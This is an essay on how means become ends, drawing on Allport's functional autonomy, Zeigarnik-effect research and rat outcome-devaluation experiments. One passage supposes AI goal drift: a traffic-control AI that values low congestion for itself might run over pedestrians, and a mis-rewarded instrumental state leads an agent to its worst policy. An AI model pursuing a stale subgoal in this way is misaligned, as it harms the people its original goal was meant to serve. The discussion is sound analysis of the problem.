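# Instrumental subgoals becoming ends in themselves in humans and AI agents

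## Means, ends and how to tell when one has become the other

People want many things only as a means to something else. A student sits an exam to get a licence, and a household saves to buy a flat. People usually stop wanting such things when the reason for wanting them goes away. Sometimes they carry on, and an onlooker may find it hard to tell whether they are slow to adjust or have come to care about the activity for its own sake. The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functionally autonomous" for a motive that no longer depends on the one it grew out of. People who think about the design of artificial agents worry about a similar change in machines. *Subgoal Stomp*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, describes it as a subgoal replacing the goal it was only meant to serve.

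### A cancelled house move

Ruth wants to live near her grandchildren. Her daughter is arranging to buy her a house in their town, and every Saturday Ruth buys ten packing boxes. Then the daughter takes a job in Ruth's town and cancels the purchase, so Ruth no longer needs to move. She still buys ten boxes on each of the next two Saturdays.

Living near the grandchildren is Ruth's supergoal, which means she values it for its own sake. Moving house, packing and having boxes are subgoals, which she pursues only because she expects each to help bring about another goal. In Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early design proposal for safe AI, a subgoal keeps its worth on two conditions: the goal above it must still be desirable, and the agent must still expect the subgoal to lead to that goal. Ruth's boxes no longer meet the second condition. She wants to live near her grandchildren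 as much as ever, but moving would no longer achieve that.

Yudkowsky (2001) defined supergoals and subgoals in roughly this way in *Re: ethics is knowable*, a mailing-list message. Finney (2001), in a reply under the same title, objected that AI researchers already used the two words relatively. In that usage, packing would count as the supergoal of buying boxes. Yudkowsky's own terms for that local relation are "parent goal" and "child goal". Most writers now call supergoals and subgoals "terminal values" and "instrumental values". AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a glossary entry, adds that nobody knows how well the idea of a terminal value fits living things. That caveat applies to Ruth too, whose wants may not divide into terminal and instrumental ones as neatly as the example assumes.

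The value of a means is calculated from how likely it is to bring about the end. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The drug itself is not assigned a utility. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would prefer to withhold it, even though their values hadn't changed. The desirability of Ruth's boxes is likewise the extent to which she predicts that having them leads to living near her grandchildren. Once the purchase is off, the boxes no longer help her do that, so their desirability should drop to zero.

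In that bare scheme, acts lead straight to outcomes and there are no subgoals. Yudkowsky makes the same point in the mailing-list message. He writes that one can always describe an agent as choosing whatever it predicts will achieve its supergoals in the long run, and that subgoals are intermediate steps that save computing power. Each time Ruth enters the shop, she relies on a cached value instead of rebuilding the case for boxes. A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an act or state is, which an agent uses without going back over the reasons. Re-derivation is working out again, from current beliefs, whether a subgoal still serves the supergoal. A stale subgoal is one that an agent keeps pursuing after it has stopped serving the supergoal.

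Caching the value of a subgoal is sensible as long as the agent notices the exceptions. In the essay's example, getting into the car is generally a good step towards reaching the supermarket, but the driver would still not rip the door off with a steam shovel to get in.

### Four explanations for the boxes

**Ruth has not heard the news** because she hasn't read her daughter's message. In this case her reasoning is sound, but she needs the news to correct her old belief. Re-derivation would start from that belief and lead her to the same answer.

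**Ruth knows, but acts on a stored value.** *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* describes how such values form in one family of learning models. The learner keeps a running estimate of an act's value and, after each try, moves it by a fraction of the gap between the actual and expected outcomes. This takes little computation, but *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that such a system cannot adjust to a change until it has experienced the consequences, whereas a planner with a causal model of the situation can adjust quickly. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* gives the example of a smoker who decides to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease but reaches for the packet on seeing it. On this account, Ruth would sincerely say that she has no use for boxes and still put ten in the trolley on Saturday.

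**Ruth gets something else from buying the boxes.** Perhaps they turned out to be good for storing jam jars, or she enjoys the chat at the till. Re-derivation would then support the purchase, since it now serves a different end. Many apparent cases of lost purpose in organisations may be like this. The essay *Lost Purposes* describes an imaginary institution that pays an employee for each car door opened, because door-openings are easy to measure. The employee does not care whether anyone reaches the supermarket. He still has a good reason to open doors, even though the institution has lost its purpose. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that an organisation that seems to have forgotten its purpose may have had a different one all along, as schools may exist partly to sort students.

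**Ruth values the boxes for themselves.** She would want them even if they led to nothing further. In *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how people acquire their ends, Rigoli (2025) gives an end a positive or negative value of its own and gives something that is only a means a value of zero, however useful it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) includes one proposal for how a means could become an end. A young child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, its mother's presence regularly precedes both, and through that association the child comes to want her presence for its own sake. Months of pleasant anticipation might, in principle, lead Ruth to want the boxes in the same way.

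Only the fourth explanation describes a means that has become an end. In the first two, Ruth's subgoal is outdated, and in the third, it now serves a different goal.

*Lost Purposes* also claims that people rarely lose track of plans they devised themselves, which should lower expectations of finding the fourth kind in daily life. Its example is that someone who learns the supermarket has run out of chocolate does not keep slamming the car door. This is one writer's impression, and it concerns a single errand, where the agent has had little chance to build up a stored value. It does not settle what happens when someone has repeated the errand for thirty Saturdays.

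### Separating the explanations

People mistake a means for an end when the two usually turn up together, according to Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, and thought experiments help by isolating one variable at a time. The same approach works on actual behaviour:

1. Remove the original end, or cut the link to it. Until this happens continued pursuit is no evidence of anything, since the agent may simply want what the thing usually brings.
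2. Make sure the agent knows. Telling Ruth is weaker than seeing her cancel the removal van. If the buying stops at this point, she had not heard.
3. Remove the other payoffs. Give her shelves for the jars and somewhere else to chat. If the buying stops now, the boxes had become a means to something new.
4. Allow time for updating. If the buying fades as worthless purchases accumulate, a stored value was behind it.
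5. See whether pursuit continues. If it does, and the earlier steps really worked, the best remaining explanation is that she values the boxes for themselves.

Step 4 is difficult to apply because a stored value can take many purchases to fade. Suppose Ruth's stored value for buying boxes is 10, the boxes now bring her nothing, and each purchase closes a tenth of the gap between the stored value and what she gets. The value falls to 9, then 8.1, and drops below 5 only at the seventh purchase. It takes 22 purchases, about five months of Saturdays, to fall below 1. Suppose instead that she values the boxes for themselves, at 4. The stored value still falls, but it levels off near 4. After three purchases, the stored value is about 7.3 in the first case and 8.4 in the second, and somebody watching her shop could not tell the two cases apart. Time that passes while the hardware shop is closed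 doesn't help either, because this kind of learner updates only on experience. So the fact that she was still buying boxes a month later would be weak evidence for the fourth explanation.

Step 3 is even harder, because nobody can list every other payoff. Some are internal. Buying boxes may calm Ruth, or may feel to her like part of being a well-prepared person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts wants of the second sort in a separate category, "realizer" desires, where the act is an instance of what the person values and so is neither quite a means to it nor a further end. And if any satisfaction counts as a payoff, the fourth explanation is ruled out by definition. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* disputes a philosopher who argues this way, claiming that a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck did it for the feeling of importance she attached to the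 decision. The paper replies that this confuses what makes the choice attractive to her with the outcome she is choosing, her son's survival.

A workable test is to offer the supposed benefit in another way. If Ruth happily takes plastic crates for her jars, she wanted storage, but if she then keeps buying boxes, storage was at most part of her reason for buying them.

An agent often pursues something both as a means and as an end. In the encyclopedia's example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. An agent with such mixed motives would pursue the thing less, but not stop, once the instrumental reasons were gone. The test therefore has to measure how much pursuit remains, because a yes-or-no answer would miss these cases.

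If Ruth stops, she may still value boxes for themselves, but less than the money or the floor space. Her stopping therefore doesn't show that the boxes were only a means. Similarly, someone who would let a sister die to stop a black hole from swallowing the Earth may still value the sister's life for its own sake.

### Why watching is not enough

Every step so far assumes something about Ruth's beliefs, which we can't determine from her purchases alone. She may know that the sale is off and privately expect her daughter to change jobs again within the year, in which case the boxes are a reasonable precaution. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simpler example. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, but we can't tell from her choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and believes they are good for her. To help her, an assistant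 should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

A repeated act doesn't always indicate a desire of any kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a woman who stutters has a tendency to stutter but no desire to.

Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that, under its model of how people choose, an observer can recover a person's goals from their choices between stretches of events, whatever the person believes about the future. The events must let the person partly judge whether their goals are being met. The person's actions alone may not provide enough information. An observer can also ask the person, "Would you still do this if that were no longer true?", though people's answers are fallible. As *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* acknowledges, we probably do not store the whole history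 of how we came to hold our values.

Treating a means even slightly as an end can lead an agent to do very badly. Marklund and colleagues construct a world with three states: a common state worth 0, an instrumental state worth -1 per step, and a terminal state worth, for example, 100. The agent can reach the terminal state only through the instrumental state, and each visit sends it back to the common state for an average of 100 steps. An agent that keeps completing this cycle averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a designer mistakenly assigns the instrumental state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the terminal reward. Staying there appears to yield 5 per step, compared with about 1.03 for completing the cycle, so the agent stays and actually loses 1 per step, the worst result any policy can produce in that world. The result covers one deliberately simple environment, and Marklund and colleagues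 leave a general theorem to future work. Still, it shows that slightly rewarding a means isn't necessarily harmless, even when the means usually leads to the end.

In that example, a designer makes the mistake about someone else's goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that an AI agent will need subgoals for nearly any goal it has. The worry about drift is that the agent keeps pursuing a subgoal after it has stopped serving the supergoal. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a traffic-control AI that treats congestion as bad in itself, rather than because it delays people. Such an AI might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic.

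One proposed safeguard is a causal goal system, in which subgoals are only predictions about what leads to the supergoal and have no worth of their own. If Ruth were built that way and her predictions were kept up to date, she would leave the shop without boxes. The design question is whether continually re-deriving subgoals from the supergoal would make an agent immune, or whether a former means could still survive in a stored value, an outdated belief, or the supergoal itself.

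## Allport's case that adult motives outlive their origins

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He therefore had to explain why people also want money, fame and virtue, sometimes when these bring them nothing else. Mill wrote that money has no more natural appeal than a heap of shiny pebbles, and that its worth lies in what it buys. Yet the desire to own it is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while a person's other wants fall away. He thought people come to want money directly by association, because it so regularly accompanies the satisfaction of other desires.

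Mill thought his theory could account for this. He argued that someone who loves money for itself has made it part of their happiness, as music or health can be. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, said this flatly contradicted Mill's claim that people desire only pleasure. Their disagreement doesn't affect the observation that people can come to love money for itself.

Mill also separated wanting a thing for itself from doing it out of habit. People keep doing many things that they first did for a reason, sometimes against their considered preference. Ruth's stored value for boxes would be a habit in this sense, while a real fondness for boxes would be a desire.

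The psychologist Robert Woodworth built a theory of motivation on a similar idea in *Dynamic Psychology* (1918), and Allport took that theory as his starting point in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). Woodworth called any course of behaviour that brings about an adjustment a "mechanism", and the neural process that starts it a "drive". A hungry animal has to do several things before it can eat, and at first hunger motivates all of them. With practice, Woodworth argued, some of these preparatory activities become motivating in themselves, and the animal or person wants to do them even when hunger plays no part.

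Allport argued against theories that traced every adult motive to a few needs shared by everyone from birth. On such theories, a concert artist's devotion to music is really self-assertion or a disguised sexual striving, and the collector of ornaments, the kindly philanthropist and the mother of a large family all draw on one parental instinct. Allport objected that the theorists could not agree on a list of basic needs, and that no list seemed long enough to explain the variety of things people want. He proposed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but that any bond that remains between them is "historical, not functional". The adult motive continues without the earlier one, as a tree lives on after its seed has stopped feeding it.

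Allport makes a weak claim, that the original need no longer drives the adult motive, and a strong claim, that the person now wants the thing for itself. If Ruth has started using her boxes for jam jars, her buying has outlived its origin, but she still values the boxes only as a means, so only the weak claim is true of her. Allport needed only the weak claim to defeat the instinct theories, but he often moved from it to the strong one, writing that a former means had become an end in itself. Much of his evidence supports only the weak claim.

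### People who no longer need to

Allport's everyday examples are sketches of familiar types. In one, a former sailor has become a wealthy banker but still longs for the sea. Allport says only that the man "may" have first gone to sea to earn a living, so even the origin of the motive is a supposition.

The banker knows that he doesn't need a sailor's wages, so an outdated belief can't explain his longing. A stored value could explain it, since he never goes back to sea and so has no chance to be disappointed, much like Ruth while the hardware shop is closed. Allport adds that the longing can grow over the years. A stored value alone would not make it grow, though a flattering memory might. He also doesn't rule out other payoffs, such as the company, the open air, or the reminder of being young.

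A behaviourist of Allport's day offered another explanation, that chance cues set off old patterns of behaviour. For example, an angler who always fished in fine June weather feels like fishing when the thermometer in his city home shows a warm day. Allport replied that people's interests affect which cues they respond to. In experiments by Hadley Cantril, partly with Allport himself, people with strong aesthetic interests reacted faster to words connected with art and noticed more items about art in a newspaper. This counts against a purely passive response to cues, but it doesn't show that the interest is an end, because an interest that is only a means can also direct attention. Ruth would probably have noticed every removal van in the street while her move was still on.

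The miser learned thrift in real poverty and hoards more keenly each year after the poverty has ended. The growing keenness is better evidence here because a miser saves constantly, and if saving no longer brought a reward, its stored value should have faded with so much practice. But saving may still be rewarding because it calms a fear of being poor again. That fear isn't clearly mistaken in somebody who has been poor, and an onlooker can't call the hoard useless without knowing how likely the miser thinks ruin is. So either a belief about the future or the comfort of feeling safe could still explain the saving. Experiments on money can control for some of this.

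Allport describes a good workman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even though his security and other people's praise no longer depend on his standards. In a period of cheap building, those standards may even cost him money. His careful work might be habit, since he knows one way of doing the job and would have to learn to do it worse. Or he might have a "realizer" desire to be a good craftsman. Allport's sketch doesn't show whether one of these explains the careful work or whether the workman values good work for itself.

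Allport's most carefully built example is a mother who did not want her child. She looks after him because she fears the neighbours' gossip and the law, because she does every job properly, and perhaps because he might support her in old age. Allport then removes these reasons. The son turns out to be incompetent or criminal and drains her money. The neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, and the law excuses her, but she still stands by him. This is close to the procedure for testing Ruth, except that Allport only imagines it.

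The story is probably true of some mothers. In such cases, the son has gone from a possible means of support to someone his mother values for his own sake. Looking after him is still a means, but its purpose has changed from keeping the neighbours quiet to serving his good. The sketch doesn't rule out an instinct theorist's explanation that daily contact aroused a parental instinct that had been slow to appear.

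Besides these portraits, Allport cites findings about skill. He reports that psychometric studies always find that people tend to be interested in what they do well, and he takes this as a sign that skills learned for outside reasons turn into interests. But the correlation would look the same if people practised what they already enjoyed. His example of a student supports him better, because the order of events is clear. The student takes a subject because it is compulsory or meets at a convenient hour, and ends up absorbed in it for life. Even so, he may have discovered something he would always have enjoyed had he known about it, so it's not obvious that any means turned into an end.

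Allport also mentions factory workers who speed up for a bonus and keep up the pace after the bonus stops. He cites no study for this. The workers may have formed a habit, or they may expect trouble if they slow down.

### Fears that survive their explanation

The clinical cases suggest that understanding the origin of a motive does not always weaken it. In *The Locomotive God* (1927), W. E. Leonard described an intense phobia that he traced back through his whole life. He could explain why a locomotive had once frightened him, with good reason, but not why he was still afraid, and the fear did not lift. Allport thought psychoanalysis so often failed to cure phobias, tics and stammers because what therapists called symptoms had become independent systems of motivation.

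Leonard's fear had outlived its cause, and he knew it, so ignorance can't explain why it persisted. This is a warning for any scheme that relies on re-derivation, because a person can correctly work out that a response no longer serves any purpose and still have it. But the fear was not a means that had become an end, because Leonard did not value being afraid. A stored value is enough to explain a phobia. Someone who avoids trains never has the uneventful journeys that would correct the expectation of harm, and the relief of turning back each time rewards the avoidance.

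The timing of a correction may also matter. Allport reports that C. E. Smith, in a 1934 Harvard thesis, found a conditioned fear harder to remove after a twenty-four-hour delay than immediately. Allport connects this with the advice to drive again soon after an accident.

Allport also quotes a man confined in an institution who had gone months without alcohol. The craving came back every three weeks, lasted several days, and made him ill if he could not drink. Allport grants that such cravings are partly physical but argues that their rhythm is partly acquired. Even if Allport is right about the rhythm, the man had an ordinary reason to want a drink, which was to stop feeling ill.

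### Unfinished tasks

Allport's main experimental support from human subjects came from two studies inspired by the psychologist Kurt Lewin. Lewin held that forming an intention creates an inner tension, a "quasi-need", which lasts until the person carries out the intention. Bluma Zeigarnik (1927) gave 32 people about twenty small tasks each, interrupted them on half the tasks, and reported that they later remembered more of the interrupted tasks than the finished ones. Maria Ovsiankina (1928) reported that people went back to interrupted tasks unprompted when they had the chance. Allport concluded that finishing the task had become a need that could motivate people by itself, and that rivalry or self-assertion was not needed to explain their behavior.

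Ghibellini and Meier's *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025) pooled 59 publications on these two effects. It found no memory advantage for interrupted tasks, but it did find a tendency to resume them.

| Measure | Original study | All studies pooled | Pooled without the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of interrupted against finished tasks, averaging each person's ratio | 1.90 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
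| Recall of interrupted against finished tasks, as a ratio of group averages | 1.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Interrupted tasks as a share of all tasks recalled | 61.25% | 49.43% | 49.16% |
| Resumption of interrupted tasks | 91% | 67.00% | 66.79% |

Some of Zeigarnik's result comes from her method, which was to calculate each person's ratio of interrupted to finished tasks recalled and then average the ratios. If one person recalls 8 interrupted tasks and 4 finished ones, and another recalls 4 interrupted and 8 finished, their ratios are 2 and 0.5. The average is 1.25, an apparent 25 per cent advantage for interrupted tasks, even though the two people together recalled twelve of each. The pooled ratio of 0.99, from 38 publications, avoids this problem because it uses ratios of group averages. In the eight publications with enough detail to compute a standardised effect size, Ghibellini and Meier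 found a small advantage for interrupted tasks of 0.15 standard deviations.

Zeigarnik's participants still showed a large advantage on the fairer measure. Ghibellini and Meier suggest that people worked hard at the tasks without special encouragement because professors had more authority in the 1920s. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit well with their own figures. When experimenters presented the tasks as a test of ability, the pooled ratio was 0.88, compared with 0.96 in neutral sessions and 1.07 in relaxed ones. If pressure to perform had produced Zeigarnik's result, one would expect the ratio to be highest in the ability-test sessions.

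The 67 per cent resumption rate is more robust but hard to interpret. Ghibellini and Meier compare it with a chance rate of 50 per cent, while warning that it is only indicative because the studies measured resumption in such different ways. Some experimenters left the room and watched what people did, while others gave people new tasks and recorded how strongly they tried to return to the old ones. Rates in individual publications range from 36 to 100 per cent. A person left alone with a half-finished puzzle may also resume it because there is nothing else to do, which the 50 per cent baseline does not account for.

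Boredom alone can't explain why people resume interrupted tasks. Wera Mahler found in 1933 that people did so even when she offered them interesting alternatives. In A. J. Malerstein's 1969 study, some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia, resumed a puzzle that they did not remember starting. It would be hard to attribute this to a belief that the experimenter still wanted the puzzle done. However, the patients had a twenty-minute wait to fill, and Malerstein acknowledged that his manner or passing remarks might have influenced them.

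This evidence concerns something different from the ex-sailor's longing, because the experimenters never removed the task's purpose. A participant who set out to finish a puzzle and returned to it after being interrupted was acting as any agent with an unmet goal would. Ruth's test would require an experimenter to first convince people that finishing no longer served any purpose.

Kenneth McGraw and Jirina Fiala came a little closer in 1982 by telling some participants in advance that they would be paid for taking part. Those participants resumed the task less often. Ghibellini and Meier report the original interpretation, that the payment replaced the goal of finishing with the goal of taking part. If finishing had been an independent need, paying people to take part should not have affected it.

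### Rats that carry on

Allport cited animal studies as support, although he did not think a principle of human psychology needed it. J. D. Dodgson reported in 1917 that rats that would learn a habit only when hungry often kept performing it after they were full. H. C. Gilhousen trained rats to take a long, difficult path and then offered them a short, easy one. For a time they kept taking the long path, even after they had learned the short one. W. C. Olson (1929) painted rats' ears with collodion, which dries to an irritating film, and repeated the treatment four days later. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears far more than untreated rats, although Olson could see no trace of irritation under a microscope.

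Dodgson's result bears most directly on the question, because he weakened the original motive and the behaviour survived. A stored value for the habit would produce this result, since a full stomach makes food less valuable to the rat but doesn't change what it has learned about the act. The rats may also have liked running about, or still had room for a little more food. Researchers later designed outcome devaluation experiments to separate such possibilities.

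Gilhousen left the goal in place. His rats still wanted to reach it but took a poor route, so at most they had kept an outdated subgoal when a better one was available. They knew about the short path, but may have kept to the longer one because practice had made it easier to follow. They did so only "for a time", which suggests that the longer route's stored value was wearing off.

Olson's experiment is the best controlled of the three as Allport describes them, because it had a comparison group and a physical check that the cause had gone. It is also the hardest to explain as a stored value that is slowly fading. A rat has many occasions to scratch in a month, and a value that faded at the rate of Ruth's would probably have gone well before the month was over. But scratching may be soothing in itself, and skin can stay sensitive without looking inflamed. Allport notes that we can't tell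 from the experiment whether the habit was permanent.

Allport also cites rhythms that outlast the events they were tied to. Curt Richter's rats were most active just before feeding and midway between feeds, and kept to that pattern when starved. A mollusc that burrows with the tides keeps the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. An internal clock would explain both rhythms without any value, stored or otherwise. Allport also calls a baby throwing down a spoon again and again an elementary instance of functional autonomy. This example fits even less well, because the throwing keeps itself going but was never a means to anything, so it has no earlier purpose to outlive.

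### Why nobody is driven to get dressed

As Allport recounts it, McDougall (1920), in *Motives in the Light of Recent Discussion*, objected to Woodworth's theory that practised activities turn into drives. If the theory were right, the most practised activities should drive people hardest. Yet adults have practised walking, talking and dressing to perfection, and these skills are not motives in themselves. People walk to get somewhere, for example, and dress to go out.

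Allport accepted that this was a good objection to Woodworth's formula. He answered that a skill drives people only while they are still perfecting it. A child learning to walk or talk does it for its own sake, and a learner driver is eager to master the car. Once the skill is automatic, the person uses it only to serve some other motive. Allport thought lasting interests persist because they can never be completed, since a scholar always has more problems to solve and a craftsman can always improve. Woodworth had included a similar limit in 1918, writing that a mechanism acts as a drive once it works reasonably well and before it becomes automatic.

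The reply explains walking and the scholar well, but it is much less able to explain the miser, one of Allport's own opening examples. Saving money is not difficult, and a person who has done it for forty years has presumably mastered it. By Allport's rule, saving should have become a mere tool long ago, yet the hoarding gets stronger.

Allport could answer that a hoard is never complete, since there is always more money to get. But this changes the test from whether the skill is unfinished to whether the goal is. Walking would then qualify again, because there is always further to walk. Hardly anyone minds an incomplete walk, but the miser minds an incomplete hoard because he already wants more money. Allport would therefore be assuming the desire he meant to explain.

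The ex-sailor doesn't fit Allport's rule either, since he presumably learned to sail long ago. Allport also concedes in a footnote that some people like walking or talking for its own sake and seem to go on liking it, which the rule doesn't allow for. Research on unfinished tasks offers similar evidence. Johnmarshall Reeve and colleagues (1986), whose study Ghibellini and Meier include, found that people showed interest in puzzles even after completing them. So incompleteness explains some persistence, probably including the novice driver's, but not the cases in which a means most plausibly became an end.

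### Two kinds of autonomy

In the 1960s, Allport divided functional autonomy into two kinds in *Pattern and Growth in Personality*. *Gordon W. Allport* (Höger, 2012) gives an example of each. Perseverative autonomy is the continuation of a routine that has kept itself going for a while. Children, for example, begin brushing their teeth out of obedience and later feel a need to do it. Propriate autonomy is named after the "proprium", Allport's term for the self as a person knows and feels it. It covers the interests that organise a person's life, as when a son takes over his father's firm without much enthusiasm and gradually grows into it until it is central to his life. Allport excluded biological drives such as hunger, and habits that only serve other motives, from functional autonomy.

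The division between perseverative and propriate autonomy separates the persisting rats from the devoted workman, which the 1937 paper did not do. Perseverative autonomy looks much like action on a stored value, and propriate autonomy is the better candidate for a means that has become an end. Toothbrushing is a weak illustration, though, because an adult has a sound dental reason to brush, whatever first got the child to do it.

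A sceptic can go further and argue that perseverative autonomy is only slow extinction, the gradual fading of a response that is no longer rewarded. Allport accepted that a simple conditioned reflex dies out unless the original reward occasionally returns. The rats on the long path and the mollusc away from its tides persisted only for a while, and Olson did not establish how long the scratching lasted. To answer the sceptic, someone would have to follow the behaviour through many unrewarded repetitions and find that it levelled off above zero, as Ruth's buying would if she valued the boxes for themselves.

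Slow extinction is a less convincing explanation when a man has run a firm every day for thirty years. But the firm also gives him an income, a standing in the town and people to talk to. Propriate motives last longest and also tend to bring the most new rewards, so an interest's persistence is not by itself evidence that it has become an end in itself. Better evidence would be a son who knew the firm no longer brought him any of these things and stayed devoted to it anyway.

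Höger thinks parts of the theory are outdated. Allport described motives as energies and tensions, whereas Höger holds that goal-directed behaviour stops when the goal is reached and, fatigue aside, does not depend on using up a supply of energy. He adds that current personality psychology has not really taken up the theory, though he considers its core compatible with the newer view.

Allport saw nothing wrong with a motive that had become independent of its origin. He compared it to a child who becomes independent of its parents, and he thought motives lose their tie to the past as a person matures. He believed that infants start out selfish and would stay so for life if their motives could not change. Mill had gone further and recommended that people come to love virtue for its own sake. He wanted them to love it even when it brought none of its usual benefits, because others need to rely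 on a person's conduct, and pleasure and pain are too unsteady a guide. Mill was warier of the love of money, power and fame, which often makes people harmful to those around them.

Both men therefore judged an acquired end by the conduct it leads to, and cared little whether it still served the desire it came from. If an agent's acquired end stopped serving the supergoal it had been given, someone who wanted that supergoal kept would call the change goal drift. Allport's principle applies to good and bad cases alike, since he used it to explain Pasteur's absorption in research as well as shell shock, delusions and phobias.

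## Animal experiments on actions whose outcome has lost its value

Several explanations fit Dodgson's finding that rats kept up a habit after eating their fill, and psychologists later used outcome devaluation tests to tell them apart. In these tests, the experimenter makes the outcome of an act worthless to the animal and observes whether the animal still performs the act.

### How the test works

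The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with the lever out of reach, the experimenter lets the rat eat some pellets and makes it ill, for example by injecting lithium chloride. The experimenter repeats this until the rat avoids the pellets. Finally, the experimenter gives the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers pellets.

The lever has to be absent during the illness. If the rat pressed, ate and then felt sick, it would learn from the bad experience to stop pressing, even if it stored only a single value for pressing. When the lever is absent, the rat can discover that pressing is pointless only by combining the facts that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting.

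Withholding food in the final test serves the same purpose. If pellets arrived, every press would lead to something nasty, which would directly lower the stored value of pressing. Rats learn during the test that the lever no longer delivers food, so they press less anyway. Experimenters therefore compare them with rats whose food is still good. Neither group gets any food, so a difference in their pressing should come from the value they place on the food.

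Drummond and Niv (2024) describe the two older theories that this comparison tests. Edward Tolman held that a rat learns what its action leads to, so it should press the lever less once it no longer wants the food. It should also press less if the lever stops producing food, which is closer to Ruth's situation. Edward Thorndike held that reward only strengthens the tendency to press in that setting. On his theory, the rat doesn't learn which food follows, so reducing the food's value elsewhere should not change how much it presses.

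Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the rat eat its fill of that food just before the test. They test the same rat on another day after it has filled up on a different food. The rat is about equally full both times, so the comparison removes the ambiguity in Dodgson's result.

Either method works only if the rat knows that the food has lost its value, and a change in hunger does not guarantee that. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on pressing in the no-food test unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. A rat that has only eaten pellets while hungry may expect them to taste as good as ever. Like Ruth before she reads her daughter's message, it may not know that the outcome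 has lost its value, and the same may have been true of Dodgson's rats.

Incomplete devaluation causes a similar problem, because an animal that still somewhat likes the food has a good reason to keep working for it. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) make this argument about experiments on people.

### Light and heavy training

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets and also exposed them to another food. Rats that then learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed less when tested without food, as Tolman would have predicted. Adams had reported no such effect a year earlier.

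In 1982 Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed a lever less after he devalued the food it delivered, but heavily trained rats kept pressing as if the food had not lost its value. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a long series of replications.

In 2003, researchers at Cardiff University compared the effects of light and heavy training in the same rats. Each rat learned to press one lever in one chamber, where it earned about 500 rewards, and another lever in a different-looking chamber, where it earned 50. One lever delivered food pellets and the other sugar solution. By the end of training, the rats pressed the well-practised lever about 15 times a minute and the other about 8 times. Before each test, they had free access to one of the two rewards for an hour. They then spent 15 minutes with each lever, and pressing it earned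 no reward.

Before training, the researchers had also damaged one of two neighbouring regions at the front of some rats' brains. The table shows whether each group pressed a lever less after filling up on that lever's reward than after filling up on the other reward.

| Group | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery, no damage (10 rats) | Pressed less | No detectable difference |
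| Damage to the prelimbic cortex (10 rats) | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Damage to the infralimbic cortex (7 rats) | Pressed less | Pressed less |

*Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review, considers this strong evidence that the prelimbic region is crucial for acting on the value of a goal, and that habits do not take over without the infralimbic region. It adds that researchers have not agreed on which part of the primate brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic cortex, so the rat anatomy does not map neatly onto the human brain.

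The undamaged rats knew about the change. After the tests they ate little of the food they had just filled up on and a lot of the other one. They also visited the magazine less when its usual food was the one they had eaten, even in the chamber where the change did not affect their pressing. The same rat thus seemed to treat the food as unwanted while still working for it. But checking the magazine may depend on a simpler kind of learning than pressing does, so the rat's knowledge may not have been in a form that could guide its pressing.

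Hunger still affected the well-practised habit. The undamaged rats pressed the lever for this habit less than the infralimbic group did, even after eating the other lever's food. The researchers attributed this to a full stomach weakening habits in general, whichever food has filled it. If so, the pressing no longer depended on one particular food but still depended on the need for food, which makes it less autonomous than the motives Allport described.

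Because the damage came before training, the rats with infralimbic damage may never have formed a habit, so their behaviour can't show whether a normal rat keeps its knowledge of what the lever is for. Other experiments suggest that it does. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), cite evidence that disabling the infralimbic region makes heavily trained rats sensitive to the food's value again. Moving a rat to a different chamber can have the same effect. This is what we would expect if pressing were a habit tied to the rat's surroundings, whereas a rat that had come to value pressing for itself would probably keep pressing in a new chamber.

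### How a stored value outlasts the reward

Daw and colleagues attribute the two patterns to two ways of estimating an action's value. One is to plan, using a model of what each action leads to. A planner works forward from pressing the lever to finding a pellet to eating it, then checks how much it currently wants pellets. It re-derives, on a small scale, the value of pressing from the current value of the pellet. Kool et al. (2018) explain that a planner does not need stored values, so it can change course without relearning everything, but working forward takes more time and effort than looking up an answer.

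A caching learner keeps one number for each act in each situation. The number summarises how much reward has tended to follow, but contains no record of what the reward was. Temporal-difference learning is the standard way to update such numbers. For an animal that performs a fixed series of acts, the rule is:

Q(now) ← Q(now) + α × [r + γ × Q(next) − Q(now)]

- Q(now) is the stored value of the act the animal has just performed, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces it.
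- Q(next) is the stored value of the act that comes next, or zero if the series is over.
- r is any reward that arrives immediately after the act.
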